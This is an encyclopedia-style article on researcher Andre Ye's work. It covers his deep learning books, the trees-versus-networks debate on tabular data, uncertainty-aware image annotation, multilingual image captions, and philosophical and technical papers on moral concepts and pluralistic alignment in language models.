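# Andre Ye: Work in Computer Science and Philosophy

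## Early deep learning writing and studies at the University of Washington

Andre Ye is a computer science researcher who studied computer science and philosophy at the University of Washington from 2021 to 2025 and was due to start a computer science PhD at MIT afterwards. He began by writing articles and textbooks about deep learning. As an undergraduate he moved into research, first on how image data records uncertainty and disagreement, then on morality and pluralism in language models, and later on AI tools meant to make people think harder.

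A neural network is a model built from layers of simple arithmetic units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between these units until the network's outputs fit the examples. Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers. A language model is a model trained to predict text, and usually trained further to answer requests. An annotation is a label that a person attaches to an example so that a model can learn from it. Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave according to human values or intentions.

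### Studies, teaching and first research

Ye entered the university early, through the Robinson Center's Early Entrance Program. His online CV gives his age at admission as 14, while Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Andre Ye* gives his age at enrolment as 15. Both can be true if he turned 15 between admission and enrolment. He took a BS in computer science, focusing on AI and human-computer interaction, and a BA with honours in philosophy, focusing mostly on social and political philosophy and the philosophy of science, with minors in mathematics and history. He was a teaching assistant in Python programming and discrete mathematics for four quarters. He also taught English composition and literary analysis at the Robinson Center for two years, and taught on an introductory machine learning course at The Coding School for a year.

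His early work with images was in a kidney pathology lab at UW Medicine. He worked on segmentation, which means marking which pixels of an image belong to an object, in this case cells of the kidney's filter seen under an electron microscope. He took an idea from that work to Amy X. Zhang, a professor who runs the Social Futures Lab at the Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science and Engineering. According to the school's favorable 2024 profile of him, part of a piece about prize-winning students, neither Zhang nor the doctoral student who helped mentor him had worked with medical data, so they relied on what he already knew.

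Zhang and Ranjay Krishna, another Allen School professor, advised Ye's next project, on how people from different cultures describe images. Jared Moore co-wrote three of the language model papers on Ye's CV. One of them, a 2024 paper on alignment for people whose values differ, lists Taylor Sorensen first and Ye seventh among its twelve authors.

In 2023, Ye became a Mary Gates Research Scholar. That December, according to his homepage, he joined Phi Beta Kappa and became a finalist for the Computing Research Association's Outstanding Undergraduate Researcher Award. The philosophy department named him its outstanding undergraduate scholar in 2024.

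### Articles and a first book

Before he did any of this research, Ye wrote explanatory articles on the blogging site Medium, and any recognition he had came from them. In *Data Science Articles*, Ye counts hundreds of pieces, including paper reviews, code demonstrations and surveys of the field. Medium listed him as a top writer in AI and in technology, and the data science site KDnuggets gave him a gold and a silver medal. He had about 10,000 followers by the time he stopped writing these articles.

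One article set off a public argument among the psychologist Steven Pinker, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and François Chollet, the critic Gary Marcus and others about whether neural networks do anything more than interpolate, or fill in the gaps between examples they have already seen. In October 2021, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun published a paper on the same question, *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They use the usual definition, on which a model interpolates when a new example falls inside the convex hull of the training data (the smallest convex region that contains every training point), and argue that this almost never happens with more than about 100 dimensions. But they also conclude that this definition is a poor guide to how well a model will generalise, which is what the people arguing cared about, so their result settles less than it seems to.

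Apress, an imprint of Springer Nature, published Ye's first book, *Modern Deep Learning Design and Application Development*, in November 2021, with a 2022 copyright date. Ye shortens the title to *Modern Deep Learning Design and Applications* on his own pages. An Apress editor had approached him in the spring of 2020. The book has seven chapters and about 450 pages, and it includes topics that standard introductions did not yet cover, such as model compression and neural architecture search. Model compression includes pruning, which deletes connections that contribute little, and quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. In neural architecture search, a program rather than a person tries out network designs. Each chapter after the first works through three published papers.

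The book also responds to what Ye calls "code-centric" teaching, which ties each concept to the lines of code that implement it. He writes that most teaching works this way and that students who learn from it struggle to invent anything. He compares them to an overfitted curve, which passes through every known data point but goes wrong in between. The comparison is a good one, though he offers no evidence about actual students. He did not want to do without code, and the book opens with nearly fifty pages on Keras, a software library for building networks.

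### Modern Deep Learning for Tabular Data

The second book, *Modern Deep Learning for Tabular Data* (Ye and Wang, 2022), is much longer, at 858 pages. Ye and Zian Wang, listed as Andy Wang on Ye's CV, make the case for using deep learning on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns, such as a spreadsheet of patients and their measurements. Most practitioners at the time would have told a beginner to avoid deep learning for such data and use boosted trees.

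Part I covers the principles of machine learning and how to handle tables. Part II covers how five families of network can be used on tables: plain networks, convolutional networks (designed for images), recurrent networks (designed for sequences), transformers (the design behind language models), and "tree-rooted" networks, which borrow their structure from decision trees. A convolutional network can be used on a table through DeepInsight, a method Ye had already covered in the first book, which lays out the table's columns as pixels so that related columns sit near each other. Alok Sharma, who led the work on DeepInsight, co-wrote the foreword. Part III covers techniques that can be added to any of these networks, including autoencoders (which learn to compress a row and then rebuild it), generating artificial data, automated tuning, combining several models, and interpreting what a network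 has learned.

Tables are hard for neural networks because their columns hold different kinds of data, in an order that means nothing. One column may hold ages, the next the names of clinics, and the next a blood measurement with a few enormous values and some gaps. In a photograph, every input is a brightness and neighbouring pixels are related. Many tables are also small, which makes it easy for a large network to memorise them.

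A decision tree can handle this mixture because each of its yes-or-no questions is about a single column. For example, the task might be to predict which of six invented patients will return to hospital within a month.

| Patient | Age | Clinic | Protein level | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | North | 2 | no |
| B | 51 | South | 5 | no |
| C | 47 | East | 3 | yes |
| D | 62 | North | 40 | yes |
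| E | 58 | South | 900 | yes |
| F | 66 | South | 4 | no |

The algorithm tries every cut in every column and keeps the one that leaves the least mixed groups. A common measure of mixture is Gini impurity, 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the share of patients in a group who returned. It is 0 when everyone in the group had the same outcome and 0.5 for an even split, as with the original six patients. Cutting the protein level at 22.5, halfway between 5 and 40, puts D and E in one group with impurity 0. The other four, of whom only C returned, have impurity 0.375. The weighted average for the two groups is 4/6 × 0.375 = 0.25, and no cut in another column gets below 0.4. The remaining four are then split by whether the clinic is East, which separates C from the rest. These two splits classify all six patients correctly. With six patients this is only memorising, but the method is the same with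 six thousand. The tree would be identical if patient E's 900 were 90, because only the order of the values matters.

A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, so "East" has to become a number first. Numbering the clinics 0, 1 and 2 would imply an order they don't have. The usual method is one-hot encoding, which gives each clinic its own column holding a 1 or a 0. The protein levels also need rescaling. Standard rescaling subtracts the mean (159) and divides by the standard deviation (about 332), which leaves patients B and D only 0.11 apart, while D and E are 2.6 apart. The extreme value has shrunk the difference that matters, which is between B and D, the patients on either side of the tree's cut. Replacing each value with its rank, spread evenly from 0 to 1, fixes this. If age is ranked the same way, patient D's input is (0.8, 1, 0, 0, 0.8), which represents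 age, the three clinic columns and protein level. Someone had to choose each of those steps, and a poor choice reduces accuracy.

Boosted trees build on the same questions. The method fits one small tree, then fits each new tree to the remaining errors, and adds up the trees' predictions. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the usual software for it.

### The case against "trees are better"

In *Deep Learning for Tabular Data*, a page adapted from the book's introduction, Ye argues that the preference for trees had turned from a finding into a doctrine. He appeals to David Wolpert and William Macready's No Free Lunch theorem, under which, roughly, no learning method beats another when averaged over all possible problems. Anyone who claims that trees are superior should therefore say on which problems. He objects that the studies favouring trees drew on a narrow set of familiar datasets about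 forest cover, wine quality or Californian house prices, and left out rich biological data and the recommendation systems at Netflix and YouTube, where networks had already taken over.

The theorem alone gives the argument little support, because nobody encounters all possible problems, and trees could easily be better on nearly every table people do encounter. The argument depends mainly on its empirical half, about which tables the studies sampled.

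He concedes that trees tend to do better on small and simple tables, writing, "There is no contesting this." He also concedes that tuning a network is laborious, a problem he calls irreconcilable. He is less willing to concede that trees are easier to interpret. Each split in a tree is readable, but a boosted model adds up a long series of trees that mostly predict one another's errors, and he argues that it is not obvious that a person understands hundreds of those better than a network. His boldest claim is that networks can effectively handle tables that also contain text or images, while trees cannot.

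### How the comparison stands in 2025 and 2026

The book reflects the field as of 2022, and much has changed since. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025), a survey, reports that neural networks typically struggled to match tree-based models on standard tasks until better designs and training methods revived them. Tabular foundation models have also emerged as a new kind of competitor. The best known, TabPFN, is a transformer pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. A user gives it a whole table along with the rows to predict, and it returns predictions without further training.

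Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, checked 1,053 datasets by hand, kept 51, and ran 16 models on them. With ordinary tuning, the boosted-tree program CatBoost came first. When they combined many differently configured copies of each model, networks did best on average, although LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, placed between the top two networks. The network TabPFN led on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Networks had caught up, but they needed the laborious tuning that Ye had conceded. Erickson and colleagues call the choice between trees and networks a false dichotomy, because a mixture of both beat every individual model.

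In a larger and rougher comparison, *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found the families nearly level. They collected 3,030 datasets and used the 1,815 that TabPFN could handle, running every model on default settings. Boosted trees won on 31.6% of them, conventional networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. The trees and the networks each had three entries and took the best score, while TabPFN had one, so the near tie rather understates TabPFN's performance. Trees did best where columns were heavily skewed, which fits the worked example above. Networks won on tables with more rows and more categorical columns, and TabPFN won on the smallest tables. Jiang and colleagues also show why earlier studies could disagree so sharply. With fewer than 50 datasets, the ranking changes with the choice of data, a finding close to Ye's complaint about benchmarks.

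The newest of these studies, *Beyond IID* (2026), tests harder conditions on 142 datasets. Some have up to a million rows, and others are grouped, so that a model must predict for, say, a hospital absent from its training data. Foundation models beat everything else on half of the datasets and tied for best on another fifth, but tuned trees and conventional networks still led on tables above 100,000 rows and on grouped data. Several of the researchers build the foundation models under test, which makes the findings against those models easier to believe.

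Ye's moderate claim that neither neural networks nor tree-based models are generally superior has held up well, but the bolder claim about text has not. *Beyond IID* uses a language model to convert each text column into 32 numbers, then gives those numbers to every model it compares, including the tree-based ones. A tree-based model can then make predictions from text that a neural network has processed.

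The book's methods have dated faster than its argument. It came out in 2022, so it could not cover RealMLP and TabM, the conventional networks that did best in *TabArena*, or the versions of TabPFN in all three comparisons, all of which date from 2024 or later. RealMLP is essentially a plain network with carefully chosen settings and preprocessing, so the book's advice on preparing columns has probably aged least.

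## Uncertainty and differences of perception in image data, 2023-2024

Labels for images usually require interpretation, whereas the last column of a table like the one above only records whether a patient returned to hospital within a month. Someone has to decide where the edge of a lung nodule lies, or what in a photograph is worth mentioning. Most datasets keep a single answer, with no record of whether the annotator hesitated. When several annotators disagree, researchers often take a majority vote, which discards the minority's answer. A model trained on such labels cannot learn that anyone was in doubt. Ye examined annotators' own doubt in a study of medical scans and differences between groups of people in a study of image descriptions.

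### Confidence Contours

*Confidence Contours* (Ye, Chen and Zhang, 2023) asked annotators to draw two boundaries around an object instead of one. Quan Ze Chen and Zhang had already worked on a system that let people answer a rating question with a range, and the new method applies a similar idea to areas of an image. According to the Allen School, Ye led the method's development, and he describes the approach as "leveraging human subjectivity instead of working around it." The paper received an honourable mention for best paper at HCOMP 2023, a conference on human computation and crowdsourcing.

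The annotator first outlines the pixels that definitely belong to the object, which gives the min contour. The annotator then copies this contour and enlarges the copy to include every pixel that might belong, which gives the max contour. Pixels between the two contours are uncertain, and pixels outside the max contour are definitely not part of the object. If the annotator has no doubts, the two contours are identical and form an ordinary single boundary.

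Suppose a scan shows a solid nodule of 20 pixels with a faint tail of 10 pixels that may belong to it. An annotator using Confidence Contours draws a min contour enclosing 20 pixels and a max contour enclosing 30. If three annotators each draw a single boundary instead, two might outline only the nodule and the third might include the tail. A majority vote would then keep the nodule's 20 pixels and drop the tail.

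A probability map, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, would keep the tail but leave the reader to decide where the nodule stops. If the tail's values fade evenly from 0.6 to 0.1, a cutoff of 0.5 gives a nodule of 22 pixels and a cutoff of 0.25 gives one of 27. The numbers usually come from a model that learned from single boundaries, so they depend on how the model was built as well as on how ambiguous the scan is.

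Ye and colleagues measured how well a pair of contours predicts the boundaries other people draw. Suppose a fourth annotator draws a single boundary of 26 pixels around the same nodule.

| Region | Pixels | Pixels inside the fourth annotator's boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the min | 20 | 19 |
| Between min and max | 10 | 6 |
| Outside the max | 70 | 1 |

One error, called underflow, counts min pixels that the other person left out. There is 1 here, and dividing it by the 27 pixels in either the min or the other person's shape gives 0.04. Overflow counts pixels that the other person included but the max did not. There is also 1 of those, and dividing it by the 31 pixels in either the max or the other person's shape gives 0.03. A single boundary around the 20-pixel nodule would have had the same underflow but an overflow of 7/27, or 0.26, because it leaves out the tail.

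### The annotation study and the models

The study used two sets of images. One consisted of 400 CT images from the Lung Image Database Consortium, each showing a nodule that two to four radiologists had outlined. Ye and colleagues picked the images on which the radiologists disagreed most. The other set, FoggyBlob, held 200 synthetic pictures of a central mass with blurred branches, which people without medical training could annotate. Thirty biology undergraduates annotated the CT images, and 15 other students annotated FoggyBlob. Each student annotated 40 images with each method, and each image received three students' annotations per method.

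Ye and colleagues regard the biology students as experts because the students' boundaries differed from the radiologists' no more than the radiologists' differed from one another. That standard is fairly easy to meet on these images, which were chosen because the radiologists disagreed about them.

Drawing both contours took an average of 44 seconds on the lung images, compared with 27 for a single boundary, and 45 seconds on the blob images, compared with 25. This is less than the combined time of two people drawing one boundary each. For the lung images, drawing both contours instead of one raised mental demand from 3.7 to 4.9 on a ten-point scale and frustration from 3.0 to 4.2.

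Underflow and overflow together were 19.9% lower than for single boundaries on the lungs and 41.8% lower on the blobs. Some of this improvement is built into the measure, because two contours leave a margin, and an annotator who marked nothing as certain and the whole image as possible would have no error. More tellingly, the students tended to leave a larger area in doubt on images where single boundaries disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.59 for the lungs and 0.43 for the blobs.

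The students also agreed with one another more on the min contour than on single boundaries. They agreed more on the max contour only for the blobs. For the lungs, they disagreed about the max contour practically as much as about single boundaries, although Ye and colleagues write in their discussion that both contours reduced disagreement on both datasets. It makes sense that people agree more about what is certain than about what is possible, but the max contour still depends a good deal on who draws it.

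Ye and colleagues then trained 144 configurations of four standard segmentation networks, once on single boundaries and once on the paired contours. The networks needed only a second output to predict both masks. The final training error showed no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of labels. Ordinary networks can therefore learn the new labels, but this result doesn't establish whether the areas they predict as uncertain are the ones where a radiologist would hesitate.

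Re-annotating old datasets is expensive, so Ye and colleagues also tried deriving the min and max from existing annotations. The min was the area that every annotator had marked, and the max was the area that at least one had marked. Networks learned these labels equally well but predicted much smaller max areas, and Ye and colleagues advise against using them as a replacement for re-annotation. Annotators who draw only the edge they think most likely don't record the other edges they consider possible.

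### What medical experts thought

In half-hour interviews, four doctors and a computer science doctoral student who worked on pathology images compared a single boundary, a pair of contours and a probability map, all predicted by networks for the same scans. They generally preferred the contours when a distinct structure was in doubt, such as a protrusion that might be part of the nodule. A single boundary was enough for nodules with clear edges.

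The probability map did worst. One doctor thought it showed brightness in the original scan, and another expected it to be slower to use because they would have to check the colour scale. A radiology resident pointed out that doctors sometimes already report two measurements for a nodule, one for the solid part and one for the hazy "ground glass" around it, and that the two contours could help automate this.

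These are the opinions of five people about one kind of probability map, and nobody measured whether the contours improved diagnoses. Lung nodules may also be a poor test case, because radiologists often care more about a nodule's size and location than its exact shape, and treatment usually includes a safety margin that covers most of the uncertain area. The interviewees suggested the brain and the abdomen, where edges are less clear and some operations leave little margin for error.

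### Image descriptions in seven languages

Ye next studied differences between people, working with Sebastin Santy of the University of Washington, Jena D. Hwang of the Allen Institute for AI, Zhang and Krishna. In *Cultural and Linguistic Diversity Improves Visual Representations*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) reported that a set of captions in several languages mentions 21.8% more objects than a set in one language. In a revised version, *Computer Vision Datasets and Models Exhibit Cultural and Linguistic Diversity in Perception*, the figure was 29.9%. The paper was submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR 2024 and appeared in 2025 at CVPR, a major computer vision conference, as *Semantic and Expressive Variations in Image Captions Across Languages*.

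The languages were English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Ye and colleagues translated every caption into English with GPT-4 and used a language model to turn it into a scene graph, a list of the objects in a caption, their attributes and the relations between them. "A red boat on the water" contains two objects (boat and water), one attribute (red) and one relation (boat on water). They then merged the graphs of three captions for the same image, combining words such as "man" and "person" when they referred to the same thing, and counted the objects, attributes and relations in the merged graph. If speakers of all languages mention the same things, three captions in three languages should yield about as many objects as three captions in one language.

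They did this for captions from three sources. People wrote those in Crossmodal, a dataset of 3,600 images from around the world. Google's Vertex service and the open model LLaVA produced the others. The averages for objects were:

| Source | One language | Several languages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Crossmodal) | 2.98 | 4.35 | 46% |
| Vertex | 3.48 | 4.17 | 20% |
| LLaVA | 4.78 | 5.93 | 24% |

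The human-written captions also had 66% more relations and 67% more attributes. The 29.9% in the revised version matches the average of the three gains in the table.

The 46% is probably too high. English, French and Chinese captions together mention 3.71 objects, 31% more than the average for the three languages separately, and the other two combinations listed gain about as much. The sets may also differ in their number of captions. Crossmodal guarantees only two captions per image in each language, and in the first version of the paper Ye and colleagues cut one multilingual comparison to two captions to match. Later versions describe every set as having three captions, yet the English score on that comparison has not changed. If some of the single-language sets still had two captions, part of the gain comes from the third caption in the multilingual sets.

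A small experiment avoids this problem. Ten English speakers in the United States and ten Japanese speakers in Japan described 30 images. Five English and five Japanese captions together mentioned 8.4% more objects, 7.7% more relations and 6.5% more attributes than ten English captions. The gain is bound to be smaller here because ten captions already cover most of what anyone would mention, but the smaller gain also suggests that much of the variety comes from asking more people, whatever language they speak.

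To exclude objects that might not be in the picture, Ye and colleagues repeated the count with only objects that also appear in the detailed annotations of another dataset, Visual Genome. Replacing two of three English Vertex captions with a French and a Chinese one still raised the count by 23.9%.

### Tests on models

To see whether such differences affect what a model learns, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned GIT, an image captioning model, on 1,800 images. They trained seven versions on captions from one language each and an eighth on a mixture, with all captions translated into English so that only the content varied. They measured how much the concepts in each version's captions overlapped with those in captions from each language. With Vertex captions, every single-language version did best on its own language. The version trained on English scored 0.27 on English captions and 0.22 on Chinese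 ones, while the version trained on Chinese scored 0.20 on English and 0.25 on Chinese. The mixed version scored between 0.23 and 0.25 on every set of captions.

The results are weaker with captions written by people. On Chinese captions, the version trained on Chinese scored 0.124, below the mixed version (0.131) and the one trained on French (0.130), although Ye and colleagues list the Chinese-trained version as the best. Their table for LLaVA captions repeats the Vertex scores to three decimal places, so it adds no evidence.

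Translation could have caused some of this if, for example, captions from German kept a German turn of phrase. Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess the original language of each translated caption, and it was right 16.4% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance. This near-chance accuracy makes a translation artefact less likely. But it is also some evidence against the main claim, because consistent differences in what speakers of each language mention should have helped the classifier too.

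### Do the speakers see different things?

One image in the small experiment shows a cat beside a cushion with an owl on it. All three Japanese captions that Ye and colleagues print mention the owl, and none of the three English ones do. An English speaker could easily have seen the owl but thought it wasn't worth mentioning.

In slides for a talk in November 2023, Ye and colleagues considered the objection that free text will always vary, even if everyone perceives the same scene. They replied that nobody wants to perceive everything in an image, and that free text lets people judge what is salient. They also asked whether someone has really perceived a thing if their eyes passed over it and it never registered. The question is reasonable, but we cannot tell from a missing word in a caption whether an object failed to register or just seemed unimportant.

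The LLaVA results are a good reason to prefer the weaker reading. LLaVA processes an image the same way whatever the prompt's language, yet its captions mention 24% more objects when they come from several languages rather than one. So the way the model uses each language can produce a gap of that size without any difference in seeing.

Eye-tracking is better evidence about perception. The slides describe a 2005 experiment by Chua, Boland and Nisbett in which Americans looked at the foreground earlier and for longer than Chinese participants did. But such studies are mostly limited in scope and hard to replicate. A more direct test of the captions, which Ye and colleagues did not run, would be to have bilingual people describe the same images in both languages, then ask them about what they left out. If the same person mentions the owl only when writing in Japanese, the difference is in how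 they use the language.

They seem to have moved towards the narrower claim. They removed "perception" from the title and changed "perceive" to "describe" in a warning against assuming that all speakers of a language "perceive the world similarly".

Other work supports the narrower claim. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024) covers 31 languages and labels the contents of each image independently of the captions, which shows what speakers left out. Speakers of geographically or genetically closer languages mentioned the same things more often. These differences matter in practice because developers often train models for other languages on captions translated from English. In *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025), rewriting captions to resemble those of native speakers improved searches that match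 German and Japanese text to images by up to 3.5 points of average recall.

### Visual Discursive Datasets

Confidence Contours and the multilingual captions still treat an annotation as one person's finished answer. Ye also questioned this assumption in the next image project, which Krishna mentored. The project description on Mary Gates Endowment for Students' *Andre Ye* calls ordinary datasets "verdictive" because each sample gives a fixed label, or verdict, to some context. Ye contrasts this with "discursive" concepts such as morality, aesthetics and social norms, which people form and change through discussion, from private conversations to society-wide debates.

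A verdictive dataset would label a photograph of a painted wall "art" or "vandalism". A discursive one might record an argument about it, with one person's judgement, another's objection and the reply. This example is a guess, because the description gives no format for discursive datasets. The description also leaves open how a model would learn from an unsettled argument.

Ye planned to develop image datasets of this kind and explore the computer vision models and forms of human-AI interaction they would make possible. The Mary Gates Endowment dates the project to winter 2024, while University of Washington's *Andre Ye* has the same description under spring 2024. Neither mentions a result, and Ye lists no publication from the project on his CV. He returned to disagreement in his work on pluralistic alignment and in a later image-generation interface, but neither is one of the planned datasets.

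## Moral concepts and pluralism in language models, 2023-2024

### Machine vision as a view from somewhere

Ye's image studies treated an annotation as one person's view of a scene. In *And Then the Hammer Broke*, Ye (2024) argues philosophically for thinking of machine vision in the same way. He wrote the essay alone and read it in Forest Grove, Oregon, that April. It responds to the feminist philosopher Donna Haraway, who in 1988 criticised the "god trick", the illusion of seeing everything from nowhere. For Haraway, all knowledge is situated, meaning that people always see from a particular position. Critics often describe surveillance cameras and military drones as examples of the god trick. Ye accepts that these machines do harm but thinks the critics have looked too little at how people build them.

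The title refers to Martin Heidegger's example of a carpenter who stops noticing her hammer while it works. When the hammer breaks, she sees it as a particular object and herself as a particular person using it.

Ye divides seeing into two stages, perceiving features and turning them into knowledge. A telescope perceives the features and the astronomer turns them into knowledge. The god trick in this case is to forget that a particular instrument made the picture. A modern vision model does both stages, and the trick is to treat its output as objective. Ye thinks people can see through this version more easily, because a machine always has a particular viewpoint. Early vision programs relied on handwritten rules and missed much of the world's variety, so researchers turned to large, varied collections of labelled images. On Ye's reading, this brought them to Haraway's own view that objectivity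 comes from many partial perspectives. He cites his multilingual caption study as an example. But a dataset with wider coverage could also strengthen the illusion of objectivity, since its gaps are harder to notice.

Ye draws on the ethics of Iris Murdoch, who held that much of morality lies in seeing a situation properly before making any choice. He claims that building machine vision, which he doesn't call good or bad in itself, directs people's attention to moral reality. Ideology can lead a soldier to kill an "enemy" without really looking, but for a machine to recognize enemies, someone has to collect pictures of them and label their heads.

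Ye concedes that people may fix the hammer and carry on hammering without reflecting. His own opening examples, including an autonomous drone in Libya and police surveillance in Tianjin, suggest that they often do, because the builders of those systems had to spell out what they wanted and built them anyway. The person labelling heads may also never learn what the labels are for. The essay makes a fair case that the work gives people an occasion to reflect, but it has no evidence about how often they do.

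### Do language models grasp morality?

A few months earlier, in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) made the bolder claim that a language model already has moral concepts before anyone tries to align it. Mark Pock and Ye contributed equally. The argument is purely philosophical and has four main premises.

It begins with a theory of meaning that covers both people and machines. One experience, the sign, picks out another, the object, as a loud noise picks out danger for an animal or a name picks out a person. Something outside the individual, such as evolution or the rules of a language, determines which signs go with which objects. A concept is the individual's internal version of that arrangement. Having the concept of fairness therefore means having the web of connections between fairness, impartiality, effort, reward and so on. This definition doesn't require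 consciousness or intention.

The next premise is that values are social objects. A child learns "fairness" from other people, forms a partial idea of it, and slightly changes the shared idea by using the word. Fairness is the sum of everyone's ideas of it, including the contradictions among them. Pock and colleagues call the whole system of such objects the "social totality".

They then argue that a language model means things by their definition. On their account, the input text is the sign, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) is the object. Training builds clusters of associations, which count as concepts, and generating text puts meanings back into the world.

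Finally, they hold that the written record is a very good model of society as a whole, because people mainly work out their values through language. A model trained on enough of that record learns morality, including its conflicts, which is what they mean by grasping morality "in concept".

If Pock and colleagues are right, alignment removes most of the moral views a model has already absorbed and leaves those of the people doing the aligning, who ought to justify their choice. Pock and colleagues are especially critical of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they rate highly. They prefer Constitutional AI, in which a model improves its own answers using written principles, because this method relies on the model's existing understanding of those principles. They also want philosophers to study unaligned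 models. If a model approved of "helping a friend spread fake news", a researcher could treat the verdict as a sign of a moral view that exists in society, instead of correcting it straight away.

They don't claim that unaligned models are fair. The written record reflects society's injustices and leaves out much of what oral cultures know. They also accept that practical uses need some alignment.

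The strongest objection is that using a moral concept in text is different from understanding it or acting on it. A model can explain why promises matter and then break one while carrying out a task. In an appendix, Pock and colleagues address part of this objection, the complaint that people merely read meaning into a model's output. They reply that people do the same with other humans, and that denying meaning on this ground leads to solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. This reply is too hasty, because we have reasons to credit other people with understanding that don't apply to a language model, such as their having brains like ours and lives in which moral mistakes have consequences.

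The paper gives no real reply about action and concedes that models lack "causal capacities" and cannot prioritise one context over another. But moral judgement consists largely of prioritising. A nurse who knows every argument about honesty and kindness still has to decide which matters more to a particular patient. Grasping morality in concept therefore amounts to broad knowledge of how people use moral ideas, which is less than the title suggests.

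*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, concludes that models mostly imitate patterns. One study it cites found that models adapt their moral justifications to whatever political identity the prompt mentions. Pock and colleagues, who see a model as a miniature of society, could accept that result, since such a model should be able to argue for every side. The review also reports that models reproduced mainly Western norms across several languages and many moral dilemmas, which is harder to reconcile with their view.

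### Three kinds of pluralism

The idea that alignment narrows a model's range of views can be partly tested, and Ye next joined a group that did so. In *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that RLHF fits models to an average preference and treats disagreement as noise. Taylor Sorensen, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, led the work, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML. Ye was one of many co-authors, so the paper's ideas are not his in particular.

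Pluralistic alignment is alignment that serves people with different values and perspectives. The Roadmap defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic when asked a question such as whether schools should ban phones.

- **Overton pluralism:** M(x) = W(x), where W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers. The model presents every reasonable position on the ban. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.
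- **Steerable pluralism:** for every perspective a in a chosen set A, the answer M(x, a) faithfully reflects a. Asked to answer as a libertarian, the model gives an answer that follows from libertarian views.
- **Distributional pluralism:** for every answer y, P(y | x) is the same for the model as for a chosen group of people G. If 60% of the group want a ban, so do about 60% of the model's answers.

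Each definition requires a difficult choice. If W(x) is too wide, the model gives false balance, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. Steering a model towards a broad label can produce a stereotype. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions as often as people express them, and it's unclear which population a general chatbot should match. The aims can also conflict, because a model that includes every view in every answer doesn't give each view in proportion to its support.

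### Three kinds of benchmark

Most benchmarks rank models on a single objective, but a multi-objective benchmark scores each objective separately. Suppose model P scores 8 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness, model Q scores 7 and 9, and model R scores 6 and 6. P is a Pareto improvement on R because it is better on one measure and no worse on the other. P and Q tie for first because choosing between them requires deciding how much each objective matters.

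A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can shift between different balances of values on request. Each balance is a function f that combines the model's scores on those values, for example f = 0.8 × helpfulness + 0.2 × harmlessness. The benchmark can then add up f(M_f) over many such functions, where M_f is the model steered towards f. This puts all values on one scale, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that many value-pluralist philosophers reject any such scale. *The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the objection to systems that keep their objectives separate. Such a system must still choose actions, and each choice involves an implicit weighting, an arbitrary selection or a human decision.

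A jury-pluralistic benchmark models each member of a chosen jury separately, then combines their ratings j₁, ..., jₙ with a welfare function. One family of these functions is

w = ((j₁^(1−α) + ... + jₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α)),

with the geometric mean used at α = 1. A higher α gives more weight to the least satisfied juror. Suppose three jurors rate answer A at 9, 9 and 1, and answer B at 6, 6 and 5.

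| Setting | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (average) | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| α = 1 (geometric mean) | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| α = ∞ (lowest rating) | 1 | 5 |

The average favours A and the other two settings favour B, so whoever sets α strongly influences the outcome. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls jury pluralism "poorly named", because many people contribute to the process but the model's output may not represent their range of opinions.

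### Models before and after alignment

Sorensen and colleagues hypothesize that current alignment techniques can reduce distributional pluralism. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting each continuation about as often as it occurs in the training text, whereas alignment training does not. The hypothesis is a narrower, more measurable version of what Pock, Ye and Moore had claimed.

They measured the gap between people's answers and a model's with the Jensen-Shannon distance. For two distributions P and Q, let M be their average. The distance is

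√(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log(P/M).

With base-2 logarithms, the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If people split 60/40 on a question, a model that splits 55/45 is at a distance of about 0.04 from them. For a model that splits 95/5, M is 77.5/22.5, the two KL terms are 0.110 and 0.171, and the distance is about 0.37.

The Roadmap compares base models with aligned versions on survey questions, using answers from Japan, the United States and Germany, and on a 120-question personality test. These are the distances for American survey answers and for the personality test:

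| Model | US survey, before | US survey, after | Personality, before | Personality, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Alpaca version) | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA (Tulu version) | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma, 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Counting all three countries, the aligned model's answers were further from people's in 23 of 24 comparisons, the exception being GPT-3 on the personality test. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about GPT-3 because OpenAI had withdrawn the original models, and they couldn't confirm that the two they tested were the same model before and after alignment.

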